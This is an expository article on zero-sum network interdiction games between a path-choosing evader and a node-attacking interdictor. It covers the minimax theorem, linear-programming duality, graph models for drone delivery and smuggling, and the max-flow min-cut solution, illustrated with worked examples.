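# Zero-sum network interdiction games: an evader choosing paths and an interdictor choosing nodes

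## What does it mean to solve a zero-sum game?

A network interdiction game is a mathematical model with two players. The evader picks a path through a network from an origin O to a destination D, and the interdictor picks one place in the network to wait and attack whoever passes. Neither sees the other's choice before making their own. In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995), the interdictor inspects an arc, a link between two neighbouring points, and detects an evader on that arc with a known probability. *Prospect Theory for Enhanced Cyber-Physical Security of Drone Delivery Systems* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2017) puts the interdictor at a node instead, such as a hill or a tall building from which an attacker could shoot at a delivery drone or jam its signals.

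Both models are two-person zero-sum games, for which John von Neumann proved the central theorem in 1928. Solving such a game means finding the result that each side can guarantee no matter what the other does, and a strategy for each side that guarantees it.

### Two routes, two hiding places

Suppose that only two routes lead from O to D. Route A passes hiding place a, route B passes hiding place b, and the interdictor can occupy just one of the two. An interdictor who waits on the evader's route catches the evader for certain; otherwise the evader gets through. Each definite choice, such as "take route A" or "wait at b", is a pure strategy. The payoff matrix M has a row for each of the evader's pure strategies and a column for each of the interdictor's, and its entries here are chances of capture:

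| | Interdictor at a | Interdictor at b |
|---|---|---|
| Evader on A | 1 | 0 |
| Evader on B | 0 | 1 |

The evader wants a small number and the interdictor a large one. The game is zero-sum because the interdictor gains exactly what the evader loses, so the two payoffs add up to zero in every cell and one table serves both players. The game would no longer be zero-sum if the interdictor cared about the cost of an ambush or the evader had private reasons to like route A, because one player could then gain something that the other does not lose.

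A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a particular choice by the opponent. If the evader takes A, the interdictor's best response is a. The evader's best response to a is B, the interdictor's best response to B is b, and the evader's best response to b is A again. So in each of the four cells, one of the players could do better by switching.

An opponent can therefore exploit any fixed choice. An evader who always takes the same route will be caught once the interdictor works out which one it is, so the evader can guarantee only a loss of at most 1. An interdictor who always waits at the same node can guarantee only a payoff of 0. Fixed choices thus show only that the value of the game lies between 0 and 1.

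The gap between what the two players can guarantee may be narrower. *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* (Forgó, 2004) gives the example of a penalty kick in which the kicker and goalkeeper each choose right, middle or left before the ball moves. With its illustrative numbers, a kicker who always shoots to the same side can count on 5 goals in ten attempts, and a keeper who always stays in the middle concedes at most 8. But a keeper who knows that every kick will go right will dive right, and the kicker will then want to change.

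### Choosing by lottery

The way out is to let each player choose by lottery. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies: y for the evader, with y_h the probability of taking path h, and x for the interdictor, with x_n the probability of waiting at node n. A pure strategy is the special case in which one probability equals 1. Since the two players draw independently, the chance that path h meets node n is the product of y_h and x_n, and the expected payoff is the sum over all such pairs, each weighted by its matrix entry m_hn:

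y^T M x = Σ_h Σ_n y_h m_hn x_n

(The T only means that y stands as a row, so that the matrix product makes sense.)

In the game of two hiding places, suppose the evader chooses A with probability q. An interdictor at a then succeeds with probability q, and an interdictor at b with probability 1 − q. The evader's worst case is the larger of these two numbers, which is smallest at q = 1/2, where the chance of capture is 1/2 wherever the interdictor waits. At q = 0.6, an interdictor who knew the odds would wait at a and succeed with probability 0.6. Similarly, an interdictor who waits at a with probability r catches an evader on A with probability r and an evader on B with probability 1 − r. The interdictor can guarantee only the smaller of these numbers, which is largest at r = 1/2. The game is solved because the evader can guarantee that the chance of capture is at most 1/2 and the interdictor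 can guarantee that it is at least 1/2.

Choosing between two hiding places with a fair coin is optimal when the places are alike, but not when they hold different amounts. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) begins with a game in which a hider puts either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and a chooser picks a hand and keeps what is in it. If the hider uses the left hand with probability q, the expected loss is q when the chooser picks left and 2(1 − q) when the chooser picks right. The hider's best choice is q = 2/3, which makes both expected losses 2/3 of a coin. The chooser also does best by picking left with probability 2/3, which gives an expected gain of 2/3 of a coin. The chooser picks the richer hand only one time in three because picking it more often would let the hider lose less by always using the left hand.

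What the players do in these examples has a general form. The evader looks, for each lottery y, at the worst that the interdictor could do in reply, and picks the y for which this worst case is mildest. The resulting number is the min-max:

min over y of (max over x of y^T M x)

The interdictor proceeds in the same way from the other side and arrives at the max-min:

max over x of (min over y of y^T M x)

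A lottery that attains either number is a security strategy for the player concerned. Karlin and Peres call it a safety strategy, which is apt because the player can choose it without guessing what the opponent will do.

The max-min can never exceed the min-max. For any y and x, the evader's worst case under y is at least y^T M x, because the interdictor could reply with x. Likewise, the interdictor's worst case under x is at most y^T M x, because the evader could reply with y. So no value the interdictor can guarantee exceeds one the evader can guarantee. Determining whether the max-min and min-max are equal is much harder.

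### Equilibrium

An equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Let E(y, x) = y^T M x be the expected payoff. Then (y, x) is an equilibrium if E(y, x″) ≤ E(y, x) for every interdictor lottery x″ and E(y, x) ≤ E(y″, x) for every evader lottery y″. The payoff surface is shaped like a saddle at such a point, highest in one direction and lowest in the other.

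A game may have many equilibria, and in most of game theory that is a nuisance, because the players may aim at different ones and end up at none. In a zero-sum game it does no harm. Let (y, x) and (y′, x′) both be equilibria. Then

E(y, x) ≤ E(y′, x) ≤ E(y′, x′) ≤ E(y, x′) ≤ E(y, x).

The first and third steps hold because the evader would not gain by deviating, and the second and fourth because the interdictor would not. The chain begins and ends with the same payoff, so all its terms are equal. Every equilibrium therefore has the same payoff, and the crossed pairs (y, x′) and (y′, x) are also equilibria. For the drone game, Sanjab and colleagues conclude that the expected delivery time is the same at every equilibrium. The vendor sending the drone can also pick any equilibrium lottery over paths without knowing which equilibrium the attacker has chosen.

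In an equilibrium, every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability does equally well against the opponent's lottery, and no unused strategy does better. If one route in use were worse than another, the evader would shift probability away from it. This property makes small games easy to solve by hand, and it is why setting two expected losses equal gave the answer in the coin game.

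### The minimax theorem

None of this shows that an equilibrium exists. The French mathematician Émile Borel saw the importance of mixed strategies before von Neumann did, tried to prove that the max-min and the min-max always coincide, failed, and, as Forgó relates, came to doubt that they do. Von Neumann's proof of 1928 settled the question. In its basic form the minimax theorem is this: if each player has finitely many pure strategies, then

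min over y of (max over x of y^T M x) = max over x of (min over y of y^T M x).

The common number is the value of the game. The evader has a lottery that keeps the expected loss at or below the value whatever the interdictor does, and the interdictor has one that keeps the expected gain at or above the value whatever the evader does. These lotteries are called security strategies, and *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) explains that the equilibria are exactly the pairs of them. In the penalty game, the value is about 7.2 goals in ten attempts, between the earlier bounds of 5 and 8, and the kicker and keeper each choose left and right with probability 0.416 apiece and the middle with probability 0.168.

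A graph with finitely many nodes has only finitely many paths that visit no node twice, so any interdiction game on such a graph meets the hypothesis. Some later variants have payoffs that no fixed matrix can express, and these need a more general form of the theorem. Suppose each player chooses from a set that is convex (it contains every point between any two of its points) and compact (in ordinary finite-dimensional space, closed and bounded), and the payoff is continuous, convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. Then the min-max again equals the max-min. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) weakened these conditions by replacing convex and concave with quasi-convex and quasi-concave, and full continuity with one-sided versions of it. Quasi-convex means that, for any number c, the choices with payoff at most c form a convex set.

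The finite theorem is a special case because the set of all lotteries over finitely many options is convex and compact, and y^T M x is linear in each player's probabilities, hence both convex and concave. Without lotteries, the set of routes {A, B} is not convex because it contains no mixtures of the two.

Each hypothesis of the theorem matters. In an exercise from Karlin and Peres, two players each pick a number from 0 to 1, and the payoff is the distance between the numbers. The first player wants the distance to be large and the second wants it to be small. If the players cannot randomize, the first cannot guarantee a distance above 0, because the second might pick the same number, while the second can keep the distance to at most 1/2 by picking 1/2. The theorem does not apply because the distance is convex in the first player's choice, and the theorem requires it to be concave. If the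 first player can choose between 0 and 1 by tossing a fair coin, the average distance from any number the second picks is exactly 1/2, so both players can guarantee 1/2.

Lotteries do not always give a game a value. Suppose both players name a positive integer and the player with the lower number pays 1 to the other. Against any lottery, the opponent can name an integer large enough to beat almost every draw. Neither player can guarantee anything better than losing 1, so the game has no value. The set of integers is not compact, but a game can also lack a value when both players' sets are compact. Sion gives an example where the sets are compact and the payoff has the right shape, but the payoff jumps as the maximiser's choice reaches 1/2, which leaves the max-min at 0 and the min-max at 1.

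### Why linear programming duality proves the finite case

Von Neumann proved the minimax theorem using a fixed-point theorem. A more elementary proof uses linear programming, which optimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) gives this proof in full.

The evader's problem is to choose path probabilities y and a number v that make v as small as possible, on the condition that the evader's expected loss is at most v whichever node the interdictor chooses. Checking single nodes is enough because the interdictor's expected gain from a mixture of nodes is a weighted average of the gains from the single nodes, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

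We can prove a lower bound on v by giving each of these inequalities a non-negative weight and adding them up. For the two hiding places, the conditions are y_A ≤ v and y_B ≤ v, with y_A + y_B = 1. Adding half of the first to half of the second gives 1/2 ≤ v, so no lottery can bring the chance of capture below 1/2. These weights, one half on a and one half on b, are the interdictor's security strategy.

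This holds in general. There is one inequality for each node, so each node gets a weight, and the weights must add up to 1 for the sum to bound v itself. They therefore form a mixed strategy for the interdictor, and the best bound they yield is the payoff this strategy guarantees. Finding the best weights is the dual linear program, which here is the interdictor's own problem. By the strong duality theorem, if both programs have feasible solutions, the best bound equals the smallest possible v. Both always have one, because any mixed strategy is feasible when v is set to the largest entry of M in the evader's program and the guarantee is set to the smallest entry in the interdictor's. The min-max and the max-min are therefore equal.

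In October 1947, George Dantzig described linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that the minimax theorem and linear programming duality were equivalent. Textbooks have often repeated this claim, and *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) derives each theorem from the other by what it calls a simple reduction. The harder direction is to derive duality from the minimax theorem. Von Stengel shows that Dantzig's classic proof of it needs an extra assumption that is too strong for the proof to be useful, and gives a correct proof. Interdiction games need only the easier direction, which derives the minimax theorem from duality.

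### What randomising means in practice

Taken literally, a mixed strategy is a plan chosen at random. In the game of two hiding places, the evader tosses a fair coin shortly before setting out and follows the result. Von Stengel notes that the opponent may know the probabilities but not the strategy drawn. The evader could therefore announce the use of a fair coin, and the chance of capture would still be 1/2 as long as the result of the toss stayed secret.

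An evader who crosses every day needs to make a fresh random draw each time, not just use each route with the right frequency. Alternating A, B, A, B uses each route half the time, but an interdictor who spots the pattern will be waiting on the right route every day. The probabilities can also be read more loosely, as an outsider's uncertainty about a route the evader picks for private reasons, without a random draw. Both readings give the evader the same protection from capture, provided that the interdictor cannot see those reasons.

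Randomising brings no gain against an opponent who is playing a security strategy. If the interdictor tosses a fair coin, the evader faces a 1/2 chance of capture on route A, on route B and under any lottery between them. The evader randomises to give the interdictor nothing to exploit. Etessami asks students whether one should still play this way against an opponent who is plainly a fool. Against an interdictor known to wait at a four times out of five, route B carries a risk of only 0.2, while an evader who keeps tossing the fair coin is still caught with probability 1/2. But an evader who always takes B is predictable again, and faces certain capture if the interdictor's habit was a lure and the interdictor now waits on B.

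## How is a set of dangerous places turned into a game on a graph?

The payoff matrix for two hiding places was easy to write down because there were only two routes. In open terrain, a drone can fly from a warehouse to a customer along infinitely many curves, so interdiction models replace the terrain with a directed graph, which consists of nodes (points) and arcs (arrows from one node to another). The evader can travel along an arc only in its direction, so a two-way road needs two arcs. A path from the origin O to the destination D is a sequence of nodes that starts at O and ends at D, with an arc from each node to the next. A simple path visits no node twice.

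### The security graph

Sanjab and colleagues build their graph from the places where a drone is exposed. Delivery drones stay below about 400 feet to avoid manned aircraft, which leaves them within range of hunting rifles. Each place from which an attacker can target a passing drone is a threat node (called a "danger point" in the drone papers and an "ambush site" in others). The nodes of the graph are the threat nodes, O and D. An arc leads from one node to another if the drone can reach the second without passing a third. Arc k has a travel time t_k, and node n has a probability p_n that an attack there on a passing drone succeeds. *A Game of Drones* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2019) sets p_n to zero at O and D and above zero everywhere else, so the interdictor gains nothing by attacking at either end.

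Only the quickest way to fly from one threat node to the next becomes an arc, because the evader gains nothing from the infinitely many others. Let f^h(n) be the time needed to reach node n from O along path h, so that f^h(D) is the length of the whole path. If the evader swaps a slow link for a quicker one, the path still passes the same threat nodes, and the evader reaches every later node sooner. As long as a later interception or arrival never reduces the evader's loss, the quicker path is at least as good wherever the interdictor waits. Each entry in its row of the payoff matrix is therefore at most as large as the matching entry in the slower path's row, so the evader can ignore the slower path. The same reasoning rules out paths with loops, so simple paths are enough.

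This argument depends on what the evader cares about. If only capture matters, the length of a link is irrelevant, and two paths that visit the same threat nodes in a different order have identical rows in the payoff matrix. An evader who also wanted to save fuel or avoid noise might prefer a slower link, and the graph would then need both the slower and the faster link.

The path-node incidence matrix L has an entry l_hn for each path h and node n, which is 1 if the path passes through the node and 0 if it does not. Sanjab and colleagues give an example graph with ten nodes, where node 1 is O and node 10 is D. For the path through nodes 1, 2, 5, 7 and 10, the row in L has a 1 in those five columns, and f^h(5) is the travel time from node 1 to node 2 plus the travel time from node 2 to node 5.

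The evader now has finitely many pure strategies, but there may be a great many. Suppose the evader must cross 20 rivers in turn, each with two bridges, and can go from any bridge to either bridge over the next river. The graph has only 40 threat nodes but 2^20 paths, more than a million.

### The two-route network

A much smaller graph, the two-route network, shows the evader's dilemma. Route A takes 10 minutes and passes threat node a at minute 5, while route B takes 12 minutes and passes threat node b at minute 6. An attack succeeds with probability p_a = 0.8 at a and p_b = 0.5 at b.

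| Route | Threat node on it | Time to reach the threat node | Time to reach D | Attack success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | f^A(a) = 5 | f^A(D) = 10 | 0.8 |
| B | b | f^B(b) = 6 | f^B(D) = 12 | 0.5 |

The graph has four nodes and four arcs, with two arcs on each route. Without an interdictor, the evader would always take route A, which is two minutes faster. The interdictor can be on only one route, and meeting the interdictor is worse for the evader on A. Whether the evader should spend two more minutes to lower the risk depends on what the payoff measures.

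### What the graph leaves out

Both players know every p_n. Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2016) make a similar assumption in *Optimal players policies for discrete and continuous ambush games*, where a traveller crosses a region in which an opponent sets ambushes. Both sides know the possible sites and the harm an ambush at each would do, and only their choices are secret. Assuming that p_n is known is a strong assumption for drones, because an operator who has never lost a drone near a certain hill has little evidence for estimating p_n there. The model also uses a single number for each node, so a drone that races past faces the same risk as one that lingers.

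In the graph model, the drone is at risk only at nodes, although a real rifle covers an area. In *A Game of Drones*, a danger point may stand for an area, but then every drone that enters the area runs the same risk, even one that only clips the edge. Boidot and colleagues also study the problem without a graph. In that version, a traveller moves through a plane with obstacles, and the ambusher has a certain reach. The value of the game depends on the length of the shortest barrier that separates the origin from the destination, measured in a way that accounts for the ambusher's reach. Boidot and colleagues then link random points in the plane into a graph. They show that, for a certain family of such graphs, the value of the game on the graph approaches the value in the plane as the number of points grows.

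In a model with one attack at one node, the map and the interdictor are fixed. *MLN-EIGS* (2026) instead deals with a fugitive on a road network whose traffic changes. It describes an escape route as a list of nodes and the time the fugitive is at each, and a pursuer captures the fugitive only by being at the same node at the same time. An ordinary graph can represent this if it has a separate copy of each node for each moment, but it grows quickly, so fifty junctions followed minute by minute for an hour need 3,000 copies. A pursuer who waits at one junction for ten minutes occupies ten of those copies, so the model with one attack at one node no longer fits.

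Both players choose before the journey starts and cannot change their choices on the way. If the interdictor could watch the evader and give chase, this would be a pursuit-evasion game, a different and usually harder problem.

### Attacking nodes or attacking arcs

A model with attacks on arcs, such as Washburn and Wood's, is easy to convert into one with attacks on nodes, and the reverse.

Splitting each threat node n into two nodes, n-in and n-out, joined by an arc from n-in to n-out, turns attacks on nodes into attacks on arcs. Every arc that ended at n now ends at n-in, and every arc that started at n now starts at n-out, so any path that passed through n must take the new arc. If the new arc has travel time 0 and attack success probability p_n, and attacks on all the original arcs fail, the evader has the same paths as before, with the same times and risks. In the two-route network,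 route A becomes O, a-in, a-out, D, and the graph grows from four nodes and four arcs to six of each.

Placing a new node on each arc that the interdictor can attack turns attacks on arcs into attacks on nodes. If the payoff depends on time, the node's position matters, because an evader stopped early in a long arc has wasted less time than one stopped near the end.

Splitting every node of a graph with N nodes and E arcs gives 2N nodes and N + E arcs, so an algorithm that is fast for arc attacks is also fast for node attacks. Researchers have still tried to avoid splitting. Wollmer (1968), in *Maximizing Flow Through a Network With Node and Arc Capacities*, already treated artificial nodes as the usual practice, and gave an algorithm that needs only half as many nodes because it doesn't use them. Kennedy, Deckro and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal Interdiction*, objected that splitting enlarges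 the network and may not be intuitive to the decision-maker, and proposed a formulation that refers to nodes directly.

### Other choices in setting up the game

An interdictor with several teams can attack several places at once. On a graph with 40 threat nodes, there are 40 ways to place one attack, 780 ways to place two and 658,008 ways to place five. In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025) let the interdictor attack any set of arcs as long as the total resources needed fit within a budget. They developed the model with the US Office of Naval Research for vehicles that must cross hostile territory.

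When a path meets several attacks, the payoff depends on whether one successful attack ends the journey. In *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (2025), the evader loses if the path includes even one guarded road. If the guards could fail, an evader facing two independent attacks with success probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 would get past both with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the chance of capture would be 0.9. In the ambush game of Boidot and colleagues, the traveller continues after an ambush and the losses add up, so two ambushes with losses of 0.8 and 0.5 give a total loss of 1.3.

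A successful attack can also send the evader back to the start. Both drone papers model attacks this way, since the operator has to send a replacement from O. In the 2017 paper, the police clear the path after the first attack, and the replacement flies it safely. In the 2019 paper, the replacement leaves after a re-handling time t_a and faces the same danger, as does any later one, until a drone gets through.

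The game also depends on what the evader knows about the interdictor's choice. Washburn (2014), in *Network Interdiction*, separates models in which the evader knows what the interdictor has done from games in which the interdictor can keep it secret. For example, a driver can learn that a bridge is down before choosing a road, but not where a sniper is hiding. *A Game of Drones* and *MLN-EIGS* include an intermediate case, in which the interdictor commits to a random choice with fixed probabilities and the evader knows the probabilities but not the outcome.

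### From rail traffic to drones

The oldest of these models were about stopping traffic. In 1955, analysts studied how to cut all rail traffic from the Soviet Union into eastern Europe with the least effort (Royset and Wood, 2007, *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*). In such a problem, each arc has a capacity, the most that can pass along it. A cut is a set of arcs that contains at least one arc of every path from O to D. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow from O to D equals the smallest total capacity of any cut.

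Wollmer (1964), in *Removing Arcs from a Network*, asked which n arcs to remove to reduce the maximum flow the most. Wollmer had road repairs and traffic accidents in mind, so there was no opponent. The best arcs to remove may lie outside the smallest cut. Suppose two roads of capacity 5 lead from O to a depot, and two roads of capacities 8 and 4 lead from the depot to D. The first pair of roads is the smallest cut, so the maximum flow is 10. Closing one of those roads leaves a flow of 5, but closing the road of capacity 8 leaves only 4.

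Wollmer's algorithm works on networks that can be drawn flat without arcs crossing, even after adding one arc running outward from O and another from D. Each cut then corresponds to a route through a second network, where each arc's length is the capacity of the original arc it crosses. Removing n arcs means setting n of these lengths to zero, and the problem becomes finding the shortest route.

In 1993 Kevin Wood turned this into a contest with an interdictor who has a budget of R. Destroying arc k, which has capacity u_k, costs r_k. Royset and Wood show that the interdictor's problem is to find the cut with the least capacity left after the budget is spent on it as well as possible. Wood proved that this problem is strongly NP-complete on general networks, even if all arcs cost the same to destroy. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class NP, and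 no such algorithm is known. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013) contrasts this with Wollmer's case, where a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

*Layered Graph Security Games* credits Wollmer with starting the field, while *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (2026) starts with Wood. The latter also traces the history of a related problem, in which the interdictor lengthens the evader's shortest path instead of reducing a flow. Corley and Sha (1982) and Ball and colleagues (1989) looked for the arc or node whose removal does the most damage, and Israeli and Wood (2002) gave the interdictor a budget for adding delays.

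Games with a hidden interdictor began separately, with *Ambushing Random Walks I* (Ruckle, Fennell and colleagues, 1976), in which one player crosses a rectangular lattice where the other has placed obstacles. *Ambushing Random Walks III* (Ruckle and Reay, 1981) moved the game to a continuous rectangle and allowed the payoff to depend on how far the traveller gets before the first ambush, a precursor of payoffs that count time. Boidot and colleagues note that Ruckle's results hold only for rectangles without obstacles.

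Washburn and Wood extended games with a hidden interdictor to general networks in 1995. Their evader represented smugglers moving drugs and precursor chemicals by river, road and air through Latin America and the Caribbean. The drone papers of 2017 and 2019 moved the attack to nodes and used travel time as the payoff. The 2019 paper also covers the reverse situation, which has the same mathematics, where the drone is the intruder and the interdictor is an anti-drone system protecting, say, an airport.

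### The standard versions

In the table below, h is the evader's path. For games with several attacks, z_e is 1 if the interdictor attacks arc e and 0 otherwise. The normal cost of using arc e is c_e, and an attack adds d_e. The loss from an ambush at node n is α_n. In the first row, the payoff is the flow that still gets through, which the evader wants to be large. In every other row, the evader wants a small payoff.

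| Version | Attack on | Payoff | What the evader knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow interdiction: Wollmer, Royset and Wood | several arcs | smallest value, over all cuts C, of Σ_{e in C} u_e(1 − z_e) | the attacked arcs |
| Shortest-path interdiction: Israeli and Wood | several arcs | Σ_{e on h} (c_e + d_e z_e) | the attacked arcs |
| Contested routes: Černý and colleagues | several arcs | Σ_{e on h} (c_e + d_e z_e) | nothing |
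| Urban security: *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* | several arcs | 1 if h uses an attacked arc, otherwise 0 | nothing |
| Detection: Washburn and Wood | one arc e | p_e if e is on h, otherwise 0 | nothing |
| Ambush: Boidot and colleagues | one node n | l_hn α_n | nothing |
| Delivery time, one interception at most: Sanjab and colleagues, 2017 | one node n | f^h(D) + l_hn p_n f^h(n) | nothing |
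| Delivery time with restarts: Sanjab and colleagues, 2019 | one node n | f^h(D) + l_hn (f^h(n) + t_a) p_n/(1 − p_n) | the node, or the odds |

Shortest-path interdiction and contested route planning have the same payoff formula, but they are different games because the evader sees the attacks before choosing a path only in shortest-path interdiction. Setting α_n to p_n turns the ambush game into a detection game on nodes.

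Suppose that in the two-route network the evader takes route A and the interdictor waits at a. If the payoff is the probability of capture, it is 0.8. If the payoff is the expected delivery time with at most one interception, it is 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 minutes. If every replacement faces the same danger and leaves at once (t_a = 0), the expected delivery time is 10 + 4 × 5 = 30 minutes.

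## How should each side randomise when all that counts is being caught?

If the evader cares only about capture and the interdictor attacks one node, the payoff for path h and node n is l_hn p_n, which is the attack's probability of success if the path passes through the node and 0 otherwise. A linear program with one variable for each path would solve this game, but in the graph with twenty rivers and two bridges over each, it would have more than a million variables. Washburn and Wood showed how to solve the game without listing the paths when the interdictor attacks arcs, and the same reasoning works for nodes.

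### Only the passing probabilities matter

Let w_n be the probability that the evader passes node n. It is the sum of the probabilities y_h of all paths through n:

w_n = Σ_h y_h l_hn

An attack at n succeeds with probability p_n w_n, so if the interdictor attacks each node n with probability x_n, the chance of capture is

Σ_n x_n p_n w_n

The path probabilities affect this sum only through w_n, so two lotteries over paths are equally good for the evader if they give every node the same passing probability. At the twenty rivers, one evader might toss a coin at every river to choose a bridge, while another might toss a single coin at the start to decide whether to take the left bridge every time or the right. Both cross each bridge with probability 1/2, although the first evader uses more than a million paths and the second uses only two. They would fare differently against two simultaneous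 attacks. If attacks never failed, an interdictor at the left bridge over the first river and the right bridge over the second would always catch the second evader, but would catch the first with probability 3/4.

The probabilities with which the evader uses the arcs form a unit flow, meaning that one unit leaves O, one unit reaches D, and at every node in between, the probability of arriving equals the probability of leaving. The flow through node n is w_n.

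Every lottery over paths gives a unit flow, and the evader can turn a unit flow back into a lottery. To do this, the evader traces a path from O to D along arcs that carry flow and gives it a probability equal to the smallest flow on any of its arcs. The evader then subtracts that probability from the flow on each arc of the path and repeats until no flow is left. Each round reduces the flow on at least one arc to zero, so the lottery never needs more paths than the graph has arcs, which is 80 for the river graph. If the flow contains loops, the evader can delete them without raising the passing probability of any node.

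An evader can also choose at random where to go next at each node, instead of choosing a whole path in advance. Bohacek, Hespanha and colleagues, in *Game Theoretic Stochastic Routing for Fault Tolerance and Security in Computer Networks*, use this method for data packets that an eavesdropper wants to intercept. The best forwarding probabilities are hard to find directly because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the chance of interception is generally not convex in them. It is linear in the flow, so Bohacek and colleagues find the best flow first. Each router then forwards a packet along an outgoing link with probability equal to the flow on that link divided by the total flow leaving the router.

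### From the largest risk to the largest flow

The evader wants to make the interdictor's best attack as weak as possible. Against a known flow, the best attack is at the node where p_n w_n is largest, so the evader's problem is to find a unit flow and a number v that

minimise v, subject to p_n w_n ≤ v at every threat node n.

Now multiply the whole flow by F = 1/v. The flow out of O grows from 1 to F, and the flow through node n becomes F w_n. Dividing the condition p_n w_n ≤ v by p_n v turns it into

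F w_n ≤ 1/p_n

so making v small is the same as making F large. The evader's problem has become a maximum-flow problem: send as much as possible from O to D when node n can carry at most 1/p_n. If F* is the maximum flow, the smallest chance of capture that the evader can guarantee is 1/F*. To get the best lottery, the evader divides the maximum flow by F* and splits the result into paths.

In *Conflito em Redes*, a Brazilian study of the arc version, Machado and Sinotti (2004) describe the inverted probabilities as a form of congestion. Arcs where detection is likely have low capacity, so traffic backs up and the evader's flow moves to safer routes.

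The interdictor's side comes from the max-flow min-cut theorem. After each threat node has been split into two nodes joined by an arc of capacity 1/p_n, with unlimited capacity on all other arcs, the smallest cut consists only of these new arcs. It therefore corresponds to a vertex cut C, a set of threat nodes that every path from O to D must touch, and the capacities of its nodes add up to F*. The interdictor attacks only nodes in C, each with probability

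x_n = (1/p_n) / F*

These probabilities add up to 1. Every path the evader can take passes through at least one node of C, where the chance of capture is x_n p_n = 1/F*. The interdictor can therefore guarantee a capture probability of at least 1/F*. The evader can keep it to at most 1/F*, so the value of the game is 1/F*.

If some path avoids every threat node, the maximum flow is infinite, no vertex cut of threat nodes exists, and the game's value is 0.

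### The two-route network

In the two-route network, the capacities are 1/0.8 = 1.25 at a and 1/0.5 = 2 at b. Because the routes share no threat node, the maximum flow is 1.25 + 2 = 3.25. The value of the game is 1/3.25, or about 0.308.

The only vertex cut is {a, b}. The interdictor attacks a with probability 1.25/3.25, about 0.385, and b with probability 2/3.25, about 0.615. The evader takes route A with probability 0.385 and route B with probability 0.615, matching the interdictor's probabilities because each route has one threat node of its own. The chance of capture is 0.385 × 0.8 = 0.308 on route A and 0.615 × 0.5 = 0.308 on route B.

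### Why the interdictor goes more often to the worse site

The interdictor spends more time at b, where half of all attacks fail, than at a, where only a fifth do, because the evader can choose the less risky route. If the interdictor split the time equally, route A would carry a risk of 0.4 and route B a risk of 0.25, so the evader would take B. To leave the evader no better route, the interdictor has to make both equally risky, which takes more attacks at b because each attack there is less likely to succeed.

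Suppose the interdictor gets better equipment at a, so that attacks there always succeed. The capacity of a falls to 1, the maximum flow falls to 3, and the value rises from 0.308 to 0.333. The interdictor now attacks a one time in three, less often than before. The evader also uses route A less, and this shift towards b is part of the benefit of the better equipment. Even with the original equipment, 8 out of 13 captures happen at b.

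This rule applies only to nodes in the minimum cut, so the interdictor should not seek out places where attacks fail. Suppose route B also passed a second threat node, b′, where attacks succeed with probability 0.6. Since 1/0.6 is less than 1/0.5, the minimum cut would be {a, b′}, and the interdictor would never need to attack b.

A minimum cut can also have more nodes than another cut. Suppose every path crosses a single pass and then one of three bridges. Attacks succeed one time in four at the pass and always succeed at the bridges, so the pass has capacity 4 and the bridges have a combined capacity of 3. The interdictor does better by choosing a bridge at random, which catches the evader one time in three, than by waiting at the pass.

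### When routes overlap

The two-route network is too simple to show why the flow calculation is useful, because the players could solve it by just setting two risks equal. The next example has four threat nodes, P, Q, R and S. From O the evader can go to P or Q. P leads only to R, Q leads to R or S, and both R and S lead to D.

| Node | Attack success probability | Capacity | Interdictor's probability | Evader's passing probability | Chance of capture if attacked |
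|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Q | 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| S | 0.5 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Three pairs of nodes block every path: R and S, with total capacity 3; Q and R, with 5; and P and Q, with 6. A flow of 3 is possible, with 1 unit through P and R and 2 units through Q and S, so the value is 1/3. The evader takes O, P, R, D with probability 1/3 and O, Q, S, D with probability 2/3. An attack at P or Q would catch this evader with probability only 1/6, so the interdictor has no reason to attack either node.

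The evader has other optimal lotteries. The third of the flow that passes R could come through Q instead of P. The evader would then pass Q on every journey, but an attack there succeeds with probability only 1/4, which is still below 1/3.

Improving an attack at a node outside the minimum cut may not help the interdictor. If the success probability at Q doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, Q's capacity falls from 4 to 2. Q and R then have a total capacity of 3, the same as R and S, so the value is still 1/3. If the success probability at Q is 1, Q and R have a total capacity of 2 and become the only minimum cut, and the value rises to 1/2.

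### Equal probabilities and Menger's theorem

When an attack succeeds with the same probability p at every threat node, all capacities are equal, so the minimum cut is a vertex cut with the fewest possible nodes. If it has κ nodes, the maximum flow is κ/p and the value is p/κ. If capture is certain (p = 1), the value is 1/κ.

Karl Menger proved in 1927 that κ, the smallest number of nodes that blocks every path from O to D, is also the largest number of paths available to the evader that share no intermediate node. Here this follows from the flow calculation. If every intermediate node has capacity 1, some maximum flow uses only whole numbers. That flow splits into κ paths carrying one unit each, and no two of them share an intermediate node because each node has room for only one unit.

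Boidot and colleagues use Menger's theorem to solve the ambush game with certain capture. The evader finds κ paths that share no intermediate node and picks each with probability 1/κ. This keeps the chance of capture to at most 1/κ, because any node the interdictor attacks lies on at most one of those paths. The interdictor finds κ nodes that block every path and picks each with probability 1/κ. This makes the chance of capture at least 1/κ, because any path the evader takes passes through at least one of those nodes.

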